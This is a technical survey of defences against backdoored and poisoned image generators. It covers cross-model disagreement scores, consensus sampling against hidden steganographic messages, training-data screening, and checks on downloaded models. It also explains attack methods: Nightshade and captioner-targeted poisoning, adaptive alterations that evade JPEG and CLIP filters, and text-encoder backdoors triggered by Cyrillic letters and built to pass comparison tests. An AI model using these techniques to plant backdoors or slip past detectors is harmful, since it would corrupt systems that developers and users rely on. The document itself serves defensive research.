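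The accompanying mathematical argument proves that harmless and triggered prompts respond differently to small changes in $\lambda$, provided that they differ in a certain measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't prove that they do differ. Factors such as 0.2 and 20 are also not small changes. The case for SET therefore rests on the experiments, which suggest that SET is fragile. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. An operator who has no known attacks to test on couldn't tell which number of prompts to use. On IBA, SET ranked the prompts well but classified only 64.9% of them correctly, because the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place.

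The choice between these methods depends first on access. A customer of a closed service can use only the CLIP score, UFID or BlackMirror, and BlackMirror is the best of them except against attacks that produce a fixed image. It needs six images for each prompt, including the original, and took about 25 seconds on two graphics cards. It also needs a vision-language model that provides its raw scores for "yes" and "no" to act as the judge. We don't know how well BlackMirror works on GPT-Image or Nano Banana.

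If the operator has access to the weights, NaviT2I is the most practical choice for checking every prompt before generation. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with an AUROC of 99.9% for one version of Rickrolling and 82.8% for another. T2IShield can't run on that model because it depends on the older network design. SET may be worth trying against sentence-pattern triggers if the operator can first plant a few test backdoors and adjust SET's settings. BlackMirror could then examine the prompts that the faster detector flags, and its report of which object changed would help a person decide whether the alarm is real.

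## Sending the same prompt to several generators

When a generator leaves out an abacus named in the prompt, BlackMirror, the check by Li and colleagues, can't determine whether a backdoor is the cause. Sending the same prompt to two other generators could help. If both draw the abacus and the first generator leaves it out every time, the first has either an unusual gap in its training or a backdoor. If all three leave it out, a backdoor is less likely.

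The other generators' pictures also show what a normal result for the prompt looks like, so the operator doesn't need a list of suspicious styles. For example, a picture in Picasso's style would look odd beside two photographs of the same scene.

### A score for disagreement

The direct form of the check has five steps:

1. Choose at least three generators with different text encoders and training data, preferably from different developers.
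2. Have each generator make several pictures from the user's prompt.
3. Turn every picture into an embedding with the same image encoder, or have a vision-language model describe it.
4. Measure how much the pictures differ within each generator and between generators.
5. Flag the prompt if one generator stands apart from the others by more than it usually does.

With only two generators, the operator could see that they disagreed but not which generator caused the disagreement. The operator also needs several pictures, because two clean pictures of a dog in a park can differ a lot by chance.

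There is no standard formula for the last two steps, but a simple one uses the distances between embeddings. Let $W_g$ be the average distance between two pictures from generator $g$, and $B_{gh}$ the average distance between a picture from $g$ and one from $h$. Subtracting the ordinary variation leaves

$$D_{gh} = B_{gh} - \frac{W_g + W_h}{2}$$

The operator then compares $g$'s distance from the others with the distances among the others:

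$$S_g = \underset{h\neq g}{\text{mean}}\;D_{gh}\;-\;\underset{h,\,h'\neq g}{\text{mean}}\;D_{hh'}$$

Suppose generators A and B draw dogs in a park, while a doctored generator C draws cats. Say that the average distance within each generator is 0.20 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.22 for C. With invented distances between them, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Distance between generators | Ordinary variation | Difference $D$ |
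|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B and C | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

For C, the score is $0.31 - 0.13 = 0.18$. For A and B, it is $0.22 - 0.31 = -0.09$. C therefore stands apart, but it might do so on every prompt because of its house style. To allow for this, the operator can run harmless prompts first and record C's average score $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$. The final score is

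$$z_C = \frac{S_C - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}$$

If C normally scores 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.04, then $z_C = 3$, which is unusual enough to investigate.

Some attacks would leave a different pattern. A generator that returns the same red umbrella every time has a $W$ of nearly zero, which is itself suspicious. Stray characters could disrupt each generator differently, so that one draws an excavator, another a teapot and the third a dog. All the values of $D$ are then high and no single generator is an outlier, so the operator should also check the average $D$.

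The score also works only if most of the generators are clean. If two of the three developers trained on the same poisoned pictures, two generators will draw cats and the score will flag the one that correctly drew a dog.

### A proposal without measurements

*Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis for Adversarial Prompt Detection in Generative AI Systems*, an anonymous technical disclosure from June 2026, proposes the same design for language models. The system sends a prompt to models that differ in architecture, size, generation and safety training. It embeds their answers, computes the cosine distance between each pair, and combines the distances into one score. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the prompt as a possible attack. The operator doesn't have to train a detector for each kind of harm.

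The check can run alongside the main model so the user doesn't have to wait for it, and repeated alarms can count against an account. This would suit image services, where generating extra pictures takes time, though an alarm might arrive after the user already has the picture.

The disclosure's abstract contains no measurements. No one appears to have published a test of the design as an attack detector on image generators, so its detection and false-positive rates are unknown.

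The idea may work better for language models. If they have different safety training, some may refuse a disguised request that others answer, and a refusal is easy to distinguish from an answer. Image generators that accept the disguised prompt for a clown will produce similar images, so there is no disagreement to detect. An operator could recover some of that disagreement by counting refusals as outputs. If two commercial services refuse a prompt and a third draws it, the difference is worth examining.

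The nearest experiments on image generators had other purposes. Guo and colleagues found prompts that make one generator stand apart sharply, but they searched for that effect on purpose. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, looked for groups of prompts on which two generators differ. Their method measures the similarity of two prompt-picture pairs, $(t,x)$ and $(t',x')$, as a product:

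$$k\big((t,x),(t',x')\big) = k_T(t,t')\;k_X(x,x')$$

The method treats two prompt-picture pairs as alike only if both their prompts and their pictures are alike. It summarises each generator's pairs in a matrix and subtracts the second generator's matrix from the first's. Each large positive eigenvalue of the difference indicates a group of pairs that is common for the first generator and rare for the second.

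To test this, the researchers took grey and coloured pictures of handwritten digits and made two collections with 20 prompts each. They swapped the colours for ten of the prompts, and the ten strongest groups that PromptSplit found matched those ten. They then compared Stable Diffusion XL with another open model, PixArt-Σ, on nine occupations. The two models differed most on nurses and only slightly on judges. For carpenters and teachers, the difference was in the age or gender of the people shown.

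PromptSplit could help an operator audit a generator, but it can't check a single request because it needs many pictures. It compares two generators at a time. It might reveal a trigger phrase such as "beautiful cat" if enough of the prompts contained it. An invisible character would be harder to find, because the text encoder may ignore it and group triggered prompts with harmless ones. The occupation results also show that two generators can disagree strongly on a group of prompts even when there is no known attack on either.

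### Ordinary differences between clean generators

Such differences are probably the main source of false alarms. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, measured how easily one can recognise a generator from its pictures. They studied websites where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous pictures. Someone who recognised the generators could rig the vote.

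The researchers collected 280 prompts from one such site and had 22 generators make 30 pictures for each prompt. The generators included GPT-Image-1, Midjourney v6, Qwen-Image and several versions of Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, they averaged each generator's embeddings and assigned a new picture to the generator with the nearest average. This method picked the right generator 91% of the time. With only one reference picture from each generator, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

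The method works because a generator's pictures for one prompt tend to resemble each other more than they resemble another generator's. Clean generators therefore have a positive $D$ on most prompts. Subtracting the variation within each generator removes the effect of chance but leaves the difference in style, so the operator also needs the baseline from harmless prompts.

Each generator needs its own baseline. In one test, researchers drew a boundary around each generator's reference pictures and counted how many pictures from the other generators fell inside. Fewer than one in a thousand fell inside GPT-Image-1's boundary, compared with about 31% for Qwen-Image. In a group of three generators, GPT-Image-1 would probably be the outlier on almost every prompt.

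A boundary set from a small sample can exclude too many of the same generator's new pictures. In the same test, a boundary wide enough to hold 95% of the 30 reference pictures excluded 15.5% of new ones, about three times the intended 5%. This is probably because the researchers used the same 30 pictures to find the centre and set the boundary, so new pictures tended to lie a little further out.

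In a larger experiment with over two million pictures, Naseh and colleagues also found that generators were easiest to tell apart on prompts with a strong style, such as "oil painting" or "anime portrait", and harder to tell apart on prompts for a city street, a landscape or a logo. For 30 prompts with the highest possible distinguishability score, the method identified the generator every time. A site for artists would therefore have more false alarms than a site for street maps if both used the same baseline.

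A better image encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because its embeddings may also capture more of each generator's style. Accuracy in identifying the generator rose from 84% with OpenAI's older CLIP model to 91% with the best encoder in the study. An operator who wants to detect a cat in place of a dog would prefer an encoder that ignores the generators' usual styles. Comparing lists of objects instead of embeddings would remove much of the difference in style, but it would also miss backdoors that change only the style. An operator might therefore run both comparisons with separate baselines.

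An attacker could try to make a doctored picture harder to pick out. Naseh and colleagues tested small pixel changes that move a picture's embedding away from its own generator and towards another's. On 100 pictures, correct identification fell from 90% to 75% with the smallest changes and to 46% with the largest, which were more visible. The changes also worked against an encoder that the researchers hadn't used to design them. Because the changes have to be made after generation, they would suit a dishonest image service better than someone who only publishes a doctored model file.

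### Habits that look like triggers

A general baseline can't remove a difference that appears only on certain prompts, and clean generators have many of these. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, built a tool called CompCon to find them. It has a vision-language model look at pictures from two generators and list features that are more common in one. It then tests each feature $a$ on each prompt with

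$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[s(a,I_1)>t\big]\times\mathbb{1}\big[s(a,I_1)-s(a,I_2)>\delta\big]$$

where $s$ is the CLIP similarity between the feature and a generator's pictures. The result is 1 if the feature is clearly present in the first generator's pictures and clearly weaker in the second's, and 0 otherwise. A language model describes what the prompts with a result of 1 have in common, writes new prompts to fit the description, and revises it according to the results.

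CompCon found that PixArt tends to add flames when a prompt mentions strong emotions, and wet streets when it mentions loneliness or sadness. PixArt also tends to draw older men for traditional professions. SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, adds circular mandala designs to its images when given abstract prompts with cosmic themes.

These habits look much like backdoors that add an object, because in both cases a certain kind of prompt produces a feature the user didn't request. If PixArt draws flames behind an opera singer and two other generators don't, the score will flag PixArt. But the operator can't tell from the pictures whether the flames came from an attacker or from ordinary training data.

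One way to investigate a disagreement between generators is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If a generator adds flames because it associates them with anger, "a furious singer" should produce them as reliably as "an angry singer". Many backdoors depend on an exact string, so replacing "phôto" with "photo" would remove the effect. A disagreement that disappears after such a small change is therefore more suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested this method on several generators, and it would fail against a trigger that survives the rewording.

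Dunlap and colleagues also created a useful way to test a disagreement score. They made 60 artificial differences with a single generator by adding a feature to one of two otherwise similar prompts. A researcher could easily imitate a backdoor the same way by hiding the added words from the check. Both sets of pictures would come from the same generator, without the usual differences in style, so detection would look better than it would be in real use.

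### Comparing probabilities instead of pictures

Consensus sampling, the method by Kalai and colleagues that relies on several models behaving safely, avoids having to decide whether two pictures look alike. It asks how likely each model was to produce exactly the same output. The operator chooses the number of models to rely on, $s$ out of $k$, and the maximum number of rounds, $R$. The method then works as follows:

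1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it make a candidate picture $y$.
2. Compute the probability $p_i(y)$ that each model gives to that picture.
3. Accept the picture with probability

$$a(y) = \frac{\text{mean of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{mean of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

4. If the picture is rejected, start again with a new one. After $R$ rejections, abstain, which means returning no picture.

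With three models and $s=2$, two candidates might compare like this:

| Probabilities from the three models | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 0.0033 |
| 0.02, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.1567 | 0.70 |

The first candidate could be the red umbrella from a doctored model. That model almost always produces it, but the other two hardly ever would, so the method accepts it about once in 300 attempts. The second candidate is a picture that at least two models could plausibly have made. Real pictures have far smaller probabilities, but the acceptance rate depends only on the ratio between the three models' probabilities, so multiplying all three by the same factor doesn't change it.

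The operator doesn't have to know which models are safe or define what an unsafe picture is. For any set $U$ of unsafe pictures, Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability $q(U)$ of returning one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models:

$$q(U)\;\le\;R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

Here $p_{(1)}(U),\dots,p_{(s)}(U)$ are the $s$ smallest of the models' probabilities of producing something in $U$.

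The proof starts with the chance that a particular picture $y$ comes up as the candidate in a given round, which is the mean of the $k$ models' probabilities for $y$. Multiplying this by $a(y)$ cancels the denominator, so the chance of returning $y$ in that round is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities. For every $y$, this is no more than the mean over any fixed group of $s$ models, including the $s$ safest. Summing over all pictures in $U$ gives the bound for one round, and since there are at most $R$ rounds, the total is at most $R$ times that bound.

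The bound therefore does not rise, however likely a doctored model is to produce a particular picture. If each of the two safe models has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe picture and $R=4$, the combined risk is at most four in a million, whatever the third model does.

The bound gives no protection when the safe models often produce the unwanted picture themselves, as with the disguised prompt for a clown. Kalai and colleagues illustrate a similar effect in a simulation with 64-bit strings, where one of three sources hides a secret. A one-bit secret appears by chance in about half of the harmless strings, so the method does little to suppress it. Longer secrets are rarer in the harmless strings, and the method suppresses them much more strongly.

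### The cost of agreement

Safe models must have enough likely outputs in common, or the method will abstain most of the time. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of a group $S$ of safe models as

$$\Delta(S)=\sum_y \min_{i\in S}p_i(y)$$

The overlap is 1 when the models are identical and 0 when they share no possible outputs. If two out of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. That is 35% after ten rounds and just under 1% after 44, but by then the bound on risk is 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method that has to protect against every possible choice of safe models can improve one side of this trade-off without making the other worse.

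They tested the method on pictures with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that builds a picture from tokens. The threat was steganography, which means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking picture. For each of 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", they invented a 20-digit credit card number. Two sources generated pictures from Janus normally, while a third used the same model but chose the tokens to encode the number. Each source made five pictures per prompt. The third source's 150 pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from every one.

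| Method | Abstained | Returned a doctored picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=2$ | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=3$ | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=4$ | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The abstention rates fit the design of the test fairly well. The two normal sources are the same model and give any normal picture the same probability $p$, while the third gives it zero. The mean of the two smallest is then $p/2$, so each round has a one-half chance of accepting something. The method should therefore abstain about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the time for the four values of $R$. It never abstained at $R=4$, but that was probably luck.

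The test was also about as easy as possible for the method, because the two safe sources overlapped perfectly and the doctored one was very conspicuous, giving its own image a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It shows that the calculation works on real image tokens, but it doesn't test backdoors, poisoned data or adversarial prompts.

### Different models, similar probabilities

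Two generators from different companies would overlap far less than two copies of Janus. Suppose that one generator gives every token of a picture a probability 1% higher than the other does. For the 272 tokens of a small picture from GPT-Image-1, the difference grows to a factor of

$$1.01^{272}\approx 15$$

For the 6,240 tokens of a large picture, the figure is about $10^{27}$. In practice some differences would cancel out, and Kalai and colleagues point out that later parts of an output often follow from earlier choices, so small differences don't necessarily keep adding up. But they also cite experiments by Vyas and co-workers in which language models had very little overlap, even when trained the same way.

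A more basic problem is that image generators may use different codes for their tokens, so one generator may be unable to produce the exact pixels that another has made. It would then give that picture a probability of zero, even if it is a good picture of a dog. The models would need to code pictures the same way, and would probably need a common ancestor. This conflicts with the advice to choose generators from different developers.

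The operator also needs every model's output probabilities, which rules out commercial services that return only a finished picture. The proof would not apply exactly to diffusion models, because their probabilities are approximate.

Kalai and colleagues suggest building systems with more overlap. Several large models could write short hints for one small model that the operator considers unlikely to hide anything. In an image service, the large models might plan the scene for a small, trusted generator to draw, and could also check the finished output. The operator could instead multiply the chance of acceptance by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but weakens the risk bound by a factor of $2^L$, or about a thousand for $L=10$. Kalai and colleagues do not test any of these ideas on image generators in the paper.

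### Returning an answer every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It records each rejected candidate and its chance of acceptance. After $R$ rejections, it shortlists up to $s$ candidates with the highest chances. For each one, it adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities the models give it, then returns the candidate with the largest sum. This is meant to reduce the influence of hostile models that give very low probabilities to good answers.

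This adds a second term to the risk bound:

$$q(U)\;\le\;R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models, $(1-Z)^R$ is the chance that the original method would have abstained, and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the new final step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as $R$ grows. The term is negligible when the models overlap reasonably well, but if $Z$ is tiny, as it could be for long outputs, $(1-Z)^R$ stays close to 1 for any practical number of rounds, and the bound guarantees very little.

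The researchers tested both methods on simulated groups of models. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen language models for harmful requests, then altered those probabilities to create the unsafe models. The table gives averages over several group sizes. In the third column, the share from unsafe models is the remainder after subtracting the safe answers and the abstentions.

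| Method and situation | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsafe minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Reliable, unsafe minority | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Original, unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Reliable, unsafe models collude | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Because the new method answers every request, about twice as many requests end with an answer from an unsafe model as with the original method. But unsafe models produce a smaller share of the answers that users receive. With an unsafe minority, the share is 17% for the new method and 28% for the original. With collusion, it is 32% for the new method and 91% for the original.

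These percentages classify answers by the model that produced them, not by whether they were harmful. An unsafe model can give an ordinary answer, and the original method tends to accept its answers only when other models would plausibly have given them too. The comparison may therefore make the original method look worse than it is. The tests also included no images, so they provide little evidence of how often either method would abstain or fail with image generators.

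Showing no picture is a small inconvenience for the children's site, so the original method makes more sense there. The new method would suit a service that must always return something, as long as the safe models overlap enough for the second term to be small.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also proposes a variant for services that don't reveal their probabilities, in which each model scores how strongly it supports each candidate. With pictures, vision-language models could provide the scores, so the operator could use commercial generators. But the proof doesn't carry over, because a score isn't the probability of producing a picture. A hostile model could also give its own candidates the highest scores, and the operator would again depend on the scoring models' ability to recognise what is wrong with a picture.

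## Screening training data and downloaded models

Comparing generators by their pictures or probabilities can reveal an attack only after it has damaged one of them. A developer can look for poison earlier, by checking the pictures and captions before training. A user who downloads a finished model can test the file before deploying it.

The poison may be a false caption, such as "dog" under a picture of a cat, or a picture that looks normal to a person but that a model encodes as something else. In a downloaded model, the problem may be in the checkpoint, the file that holds its weights.

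An attacker can poison a large training collection cheaply. Such collections often list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list can change what later downloaders receive. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) considered attacks using domains that anyone could buy for a total of $1,000. The researchers trained a CLIP model on 400 million pictures, 1,000 of them poisoned (0.00025%), and the attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. The same kind of poison could corrupt a judge that uses CLIP.

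### Nightshade

Earlier research suggested that an attacker would have to poison close to 20% of a training set. Shan, Ding and colleagues pointed out in *Nightshade* (2023) that a collection of billions of pictures may contain only a few thousand of any one subject. An attacker who wants to spoil just the word "dog" has to compete with only those few thousand pictures.

Nightshade takes a photo of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a cat, $x^a$. It then searches for a faint alteration $\delta$ that makes a generator's image encoder $F$ place the dog photo as close as possible to the cat:

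$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. The photo still looks like a dog and keeps the caption "dog", so a person who checks the pair will find nothing wrong. A generator trained on enough of these photos learns to associate "dog" with the features of cats.

Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control Stable Diffusion XL's output for one prompt. The effect spread to related words, so poison aimed at "dog" also changed the pictures for "puppy". The attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time when the poisoned pictures were made with one generator's encoder and used to train a different generator.

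Shan and colleagues tested several defences. Filtering out pictures on which a clean model has an unusually high training error removed about three quarters of the poison, but also one in ten harmless pictures. A filter that scores how well the caption fits the picture worked well on false captions but caught fewer than half of the Nightshade pictures. Replacing the captions with ones from a captioning model made little difference, because the model usually still labelled a poisoned picture of a dog as "dog".

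The researchers proposed Nightshade as a deterrent against companies that collect artists' work from the web after being told not to. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style from generators, almost nine million times. Poisoning a picture is sabotage if the developer has licensed all its training data, but artists who never gave permission can use it to penalise developers for taking their work. A filter can't distinguish these cases, but the developer can choose what to do with the pictures it flags. Discarding them gives these artists roughly what they wanted, but removing the poison and training on the pictures anyway does not.

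### Poison that fools the captioner

Many developers no longer rely on captions from the web. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 generators and found usable documentation for ten. Every documented generator since DALL-E 3 used a vision-language model to caption its training pictures. This replaces any false captions from the web, but it also lets attackers target the vision-language model.

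The attack is similar to Nightshade, except that the altered picture has to fool the captioner's image encoder. The attacker starts with a photo of a cat and changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, until the captioner describes a dog. The developer's system then adds the cat picture to the training data with the caption "dog". *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) treats such attacks as an indirect route to the generator, separate from false captions and from altered pictures with true captions.

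Three open captioners mislabelled between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues then retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pictures, including 125 mislabelled ones for each of 25 subjects. The retrained models failed to draw the requested subject 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. On FLUX, which has a newer design, the failure rate was 99%.

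A quarter of that training set was poisoned, far more than an attacker could expect to achieve in a web collection. But when the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, only 2.5% of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The number of poisoned pictures per subject seems to matter more than their share of the training set.

### Captioning each picture several times

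A picture altered to fool one captioner may not fool another. A developer could use this to screen the data as follows:

1. Several vision-language models, with different developers and image encoders, each describe the picture.
2. A language model compares the main subjects in these descriptions with one another and with any caption that came with the picture. It reads only text, so altered pixels can't affect it directly.
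3. Several encoders score how well the picture fits the caption chosen for training.
4. The developer sets the pair aside if the descriptions disagree or if any encoder gives an unusually low score.

Encoders use different scales, so the developer should first convert each score to a rank. For encoder $j$, picture $I$ and caption $c$, let $r_j(I,c)$ be the share of clean pairs with a lower score. The rule is then to set the pair aside when

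$$\min_j\, r_j(I,c) < \tau$$

An attacker who raises the score from one encoder gains little under this rule if another encoder still gives the pair a low rank. The likely results for different kinds of poison are:

| Training pair | Descriptions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat picture with the false caption "dog" | All mention a cat | Set aside |
| Cat picture altered to fool one captioner | One mentions a dog, the others a cat | Set aside |
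| Cat picture altered to fool every captioner and encoder | All mention a dog | Missed |
| Nightshade picture of a dog | All mention a dog | Probably missed |

Nightshade evades detection because its caption is correct and its alteration targets the generator's encoder. A developer could add that encoder to the comparison and look for photos that the encoder places near cats but CLIP places near dogs. Nobody seems to have measured how well this would work, or published a test of the whole procedure.

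### How the defences fared

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested parts of it. They first applied four filters to the mislabelled pictures, setting each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Filter | Poison removed |
|---|---|
| Low picture quality | 6% |
| Low caption quality | 1% |
| High training error | 45% |
| Poor match between picture and caption, measured by CLIP | 100% |

Removing 45% of the poisoned pictures isn't enough, because about 69 of the 125 for a subject remain. In a separate test, 50 poisoned pictures spoiled the subject 82% of the time, and 25 did so 58% of the time.

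Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning also worked perfectly at first, reducing mislabelling to zero. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of both successful defences. The new attack minimised

$$\text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x+\delta)),\,\phi(x_t)\big)-\alpha\;\text{sim}(x+\delta,\,C_t)$$

where $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder, $x_t$ is a real picture of a dog and $C_t$ is its caption. The left-hand term makes the alteration survive compression. The right-hand term raises CLIP's score for the match between the altered picture and the false caption. Mislabelling rose from zero to 89% despite the compression, and the CLIP filter's detection rate fell from 100% to 6%.

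This is a poor result for a filter with one encoder, but it doesn't show whether a second, unrelated encoder would have caught the same pictures. A hint comes from another attack in the paper, in which the researchers tuned pictures against eight encoders at once and the CLIP filter removed only 13% of them. But the eight included all four of OpenAI's CLIP models, so the filter's own encoder may well have been one of them.

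The paper also includes a test with three captioners, based on a procedure that Nvidia uses for its SANA generator, in which several models propose captions and CLIP scores help pick one. When the system always took the caption with the highest score, 99% of the altered pictures received a false caption. Three captioners were no better than one here because the attacker had raised the false caption's CLIP score, which made the system more likely to select it.

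With much more randomness in the choice, the figure fell to 38%, though the poison still spoiled the subject 60% of the time. A rate of 38% is close to the one third expected if the attack fooled one of the three captioners and the system picked among them almost at random. If so, the other two captioners described the picture correctly, and the system ignored the disagreement as evidence of an attack. A rule that set aside pictures with conflicting captions would have used that evidence, but Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues did not test one.

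Their other figures allow a rough estimate. The basic attack, built against one captioner, fooled others less than 1% of the time, so disagreement should expose nearly all of it. The pictures tuned against eight encoders fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. At most 19% of them could have fooled all three. If the captioners' errors were independent, the share would be

$$0.73\times0.81\times0.19\approx0.11$$

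About 4% would fool none of the captioners, so their captions would do no harm, and the remaining 85% would make the captioners disagree. The attacker would then need to supply about 1,100 pictures to get 125 past the check. That is more work, but feasible for someone who can publish pictures automatically.

The estimate does not cover false alarms, which are a likely weakness of the plain comparison by Fares and colleagues. Comparing only the main subject should reduce them. False alarms also do less harm here than in a public service, because no user is waiting for the picture, and a developer who loses 5% of 100 million pictures still has 95 million.

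Deleting the disputed pictures would disproportionately remove unusual subjects, which captioners are most likely to disagree about and a generator may most need to learn. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues make a similar point about the filter for high training error. A developer could send the disputed pictures to another captioner or to a person before deleting them.

Commercial captioning services could add variety at a modest cost: $2,100 to caption a million pictures with both Microsoft's and Google's, at the prices in the paper. But Microsoft's service mislabelled 42% of the altered pictures and Google's 45%. An attacker can also test pictures on the services in advance and publish only the ones they mislabel. After retraining on pictures selected this way, a generator got the subject wrong 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

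The most effective defence in the paper was DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the alteration from every picture. It reduced mislabelling by the adaptive attack to 1.7%, but it took more than 26 days to clean 50,000 pictures on one graphics card. It also blurred or distorted harmless pictures enough that more than a quarter of the training set would have fallen below the usual quality limit.

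### A single detector for known poison

Another approach is to train one model to recognise the alteration itself. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on Nightshade and Glaze being freely available, so anyone can run them on ordinary pictures to make as many poisoned examples as they need.

LightShed turns a picture into a representation that suppresses its content and amplifies any added pattern. From this it reconstructs an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the alteration. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the system then calculates a detection score from the estimate and subtracts it from the picture:

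$$x_{\text{clean}} = x-\hat\delta$$

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones, which is far better than the filters that Shan and colleagues tried, and it needs only one model. A trained detector is clearly the better tool for known poison.

LightShed's weakness is that it depends on examples. The University of Cambridge says its first step is to identify pictures altered with *known* techniques. Foerster and colleagues report that one model can recognise several of these, but if an attacker keeps a new tool private, the developer has no examples of its output to train on. LightShed also can't flag an unaltered cat picture captioned "dog", because there is no alteration to detect. Comparing captions catches that mismatch easily and doesn't depend on how the attacker altered a picture, so each method can catch attacks the other misses.

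### Comparing a download with a trusted copy

If a downloaded file is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, the user can compare its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, with one from the original developer. Any change to the weights will almost certainly change the hash. The comparison takes seconds and needs no prompts.

The hash is no help with a version that someone has retrained, because its weights should differ from the original's. The user can instead run both models on a fixed set of prompts, with the same starting noise, and look for unexpected differences in the pictures. For the text encoder alone, the test is cheaper. With a trusted encoder $E$ and the downloaded one $\tilde E$, the difference on prompt $w$ is

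$$d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)=1-\cos\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)$$

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, created backdoors that pass this test. They altered only Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The trigger could be a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code. When the trigger was present, the encoder returned the embedding of a prompt the attacker had chosen, so a request for boats on a lake produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

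As in other backdoor attacks, the training rewarded the altered encoder for matching the original on ordinary prompts. That part of the objective minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)$$

where $X'$ is a set of ordinary prompts. This is the average of the very difference that the user measures, so adding more ordinary prompts to the test will hardly help.

Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that a set of 1,000 such prompts includes it is

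$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. For a Cyrillic letter in English text, the chance is probably lower still. The attack is also quick to carry out. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes and required no access to the encoder's original training data.

A better test set would include likely triggers. The user could take a few ordinary prompts and substitute or insert each of the roughly 150,000 Unicode characters, one at a time. This involves only the text encoder, so the compute is manageable, and it should expose many one-character triggers. It can't cover every phrase, because CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 words and word pieces, which gives 2.4 billion possible pairs alone.

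Struppek and colleagues assume that the image network was trained with the clean encoder, so a user can remove this backdoor more simply by replacing the downloaded encoder with a trusted copy. This does not work against EvilEdit or other attacks that alter the image network, so a detector that looks for triggers while the model is in use can still help against those.

### Testing related prompts

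Some doctored models have no special trigger and produce unwanted images from ordinary prompts. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) modified generators so that harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produced hateful memes.

The attack also caused unsafe images to appear for prompts the researchers had not targeted, and the effect was stronger for prompts closer in meaning to the target. A test set with no mention of cats might therefore still reveal the attack through "a photo of a dog". Related prompts are of little use against Rickrolling, because a Cyrillic letter has no words close to it in meaning.

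To look for this side effect, a user could write prompts for a wide range of everyday subjects and have several judges check the pictures for forbidden content. Comparing the pictures with those of a trusted copy could also reveal harmless but wrong ones, such as cats in place of dogs. A developer who regularly retrains a generator can use the previous version as the trusted copy. In Nightshade, the effect of poisoning "dog" spread to "puppy", which suggests that the same test could find poison that data screening missed.

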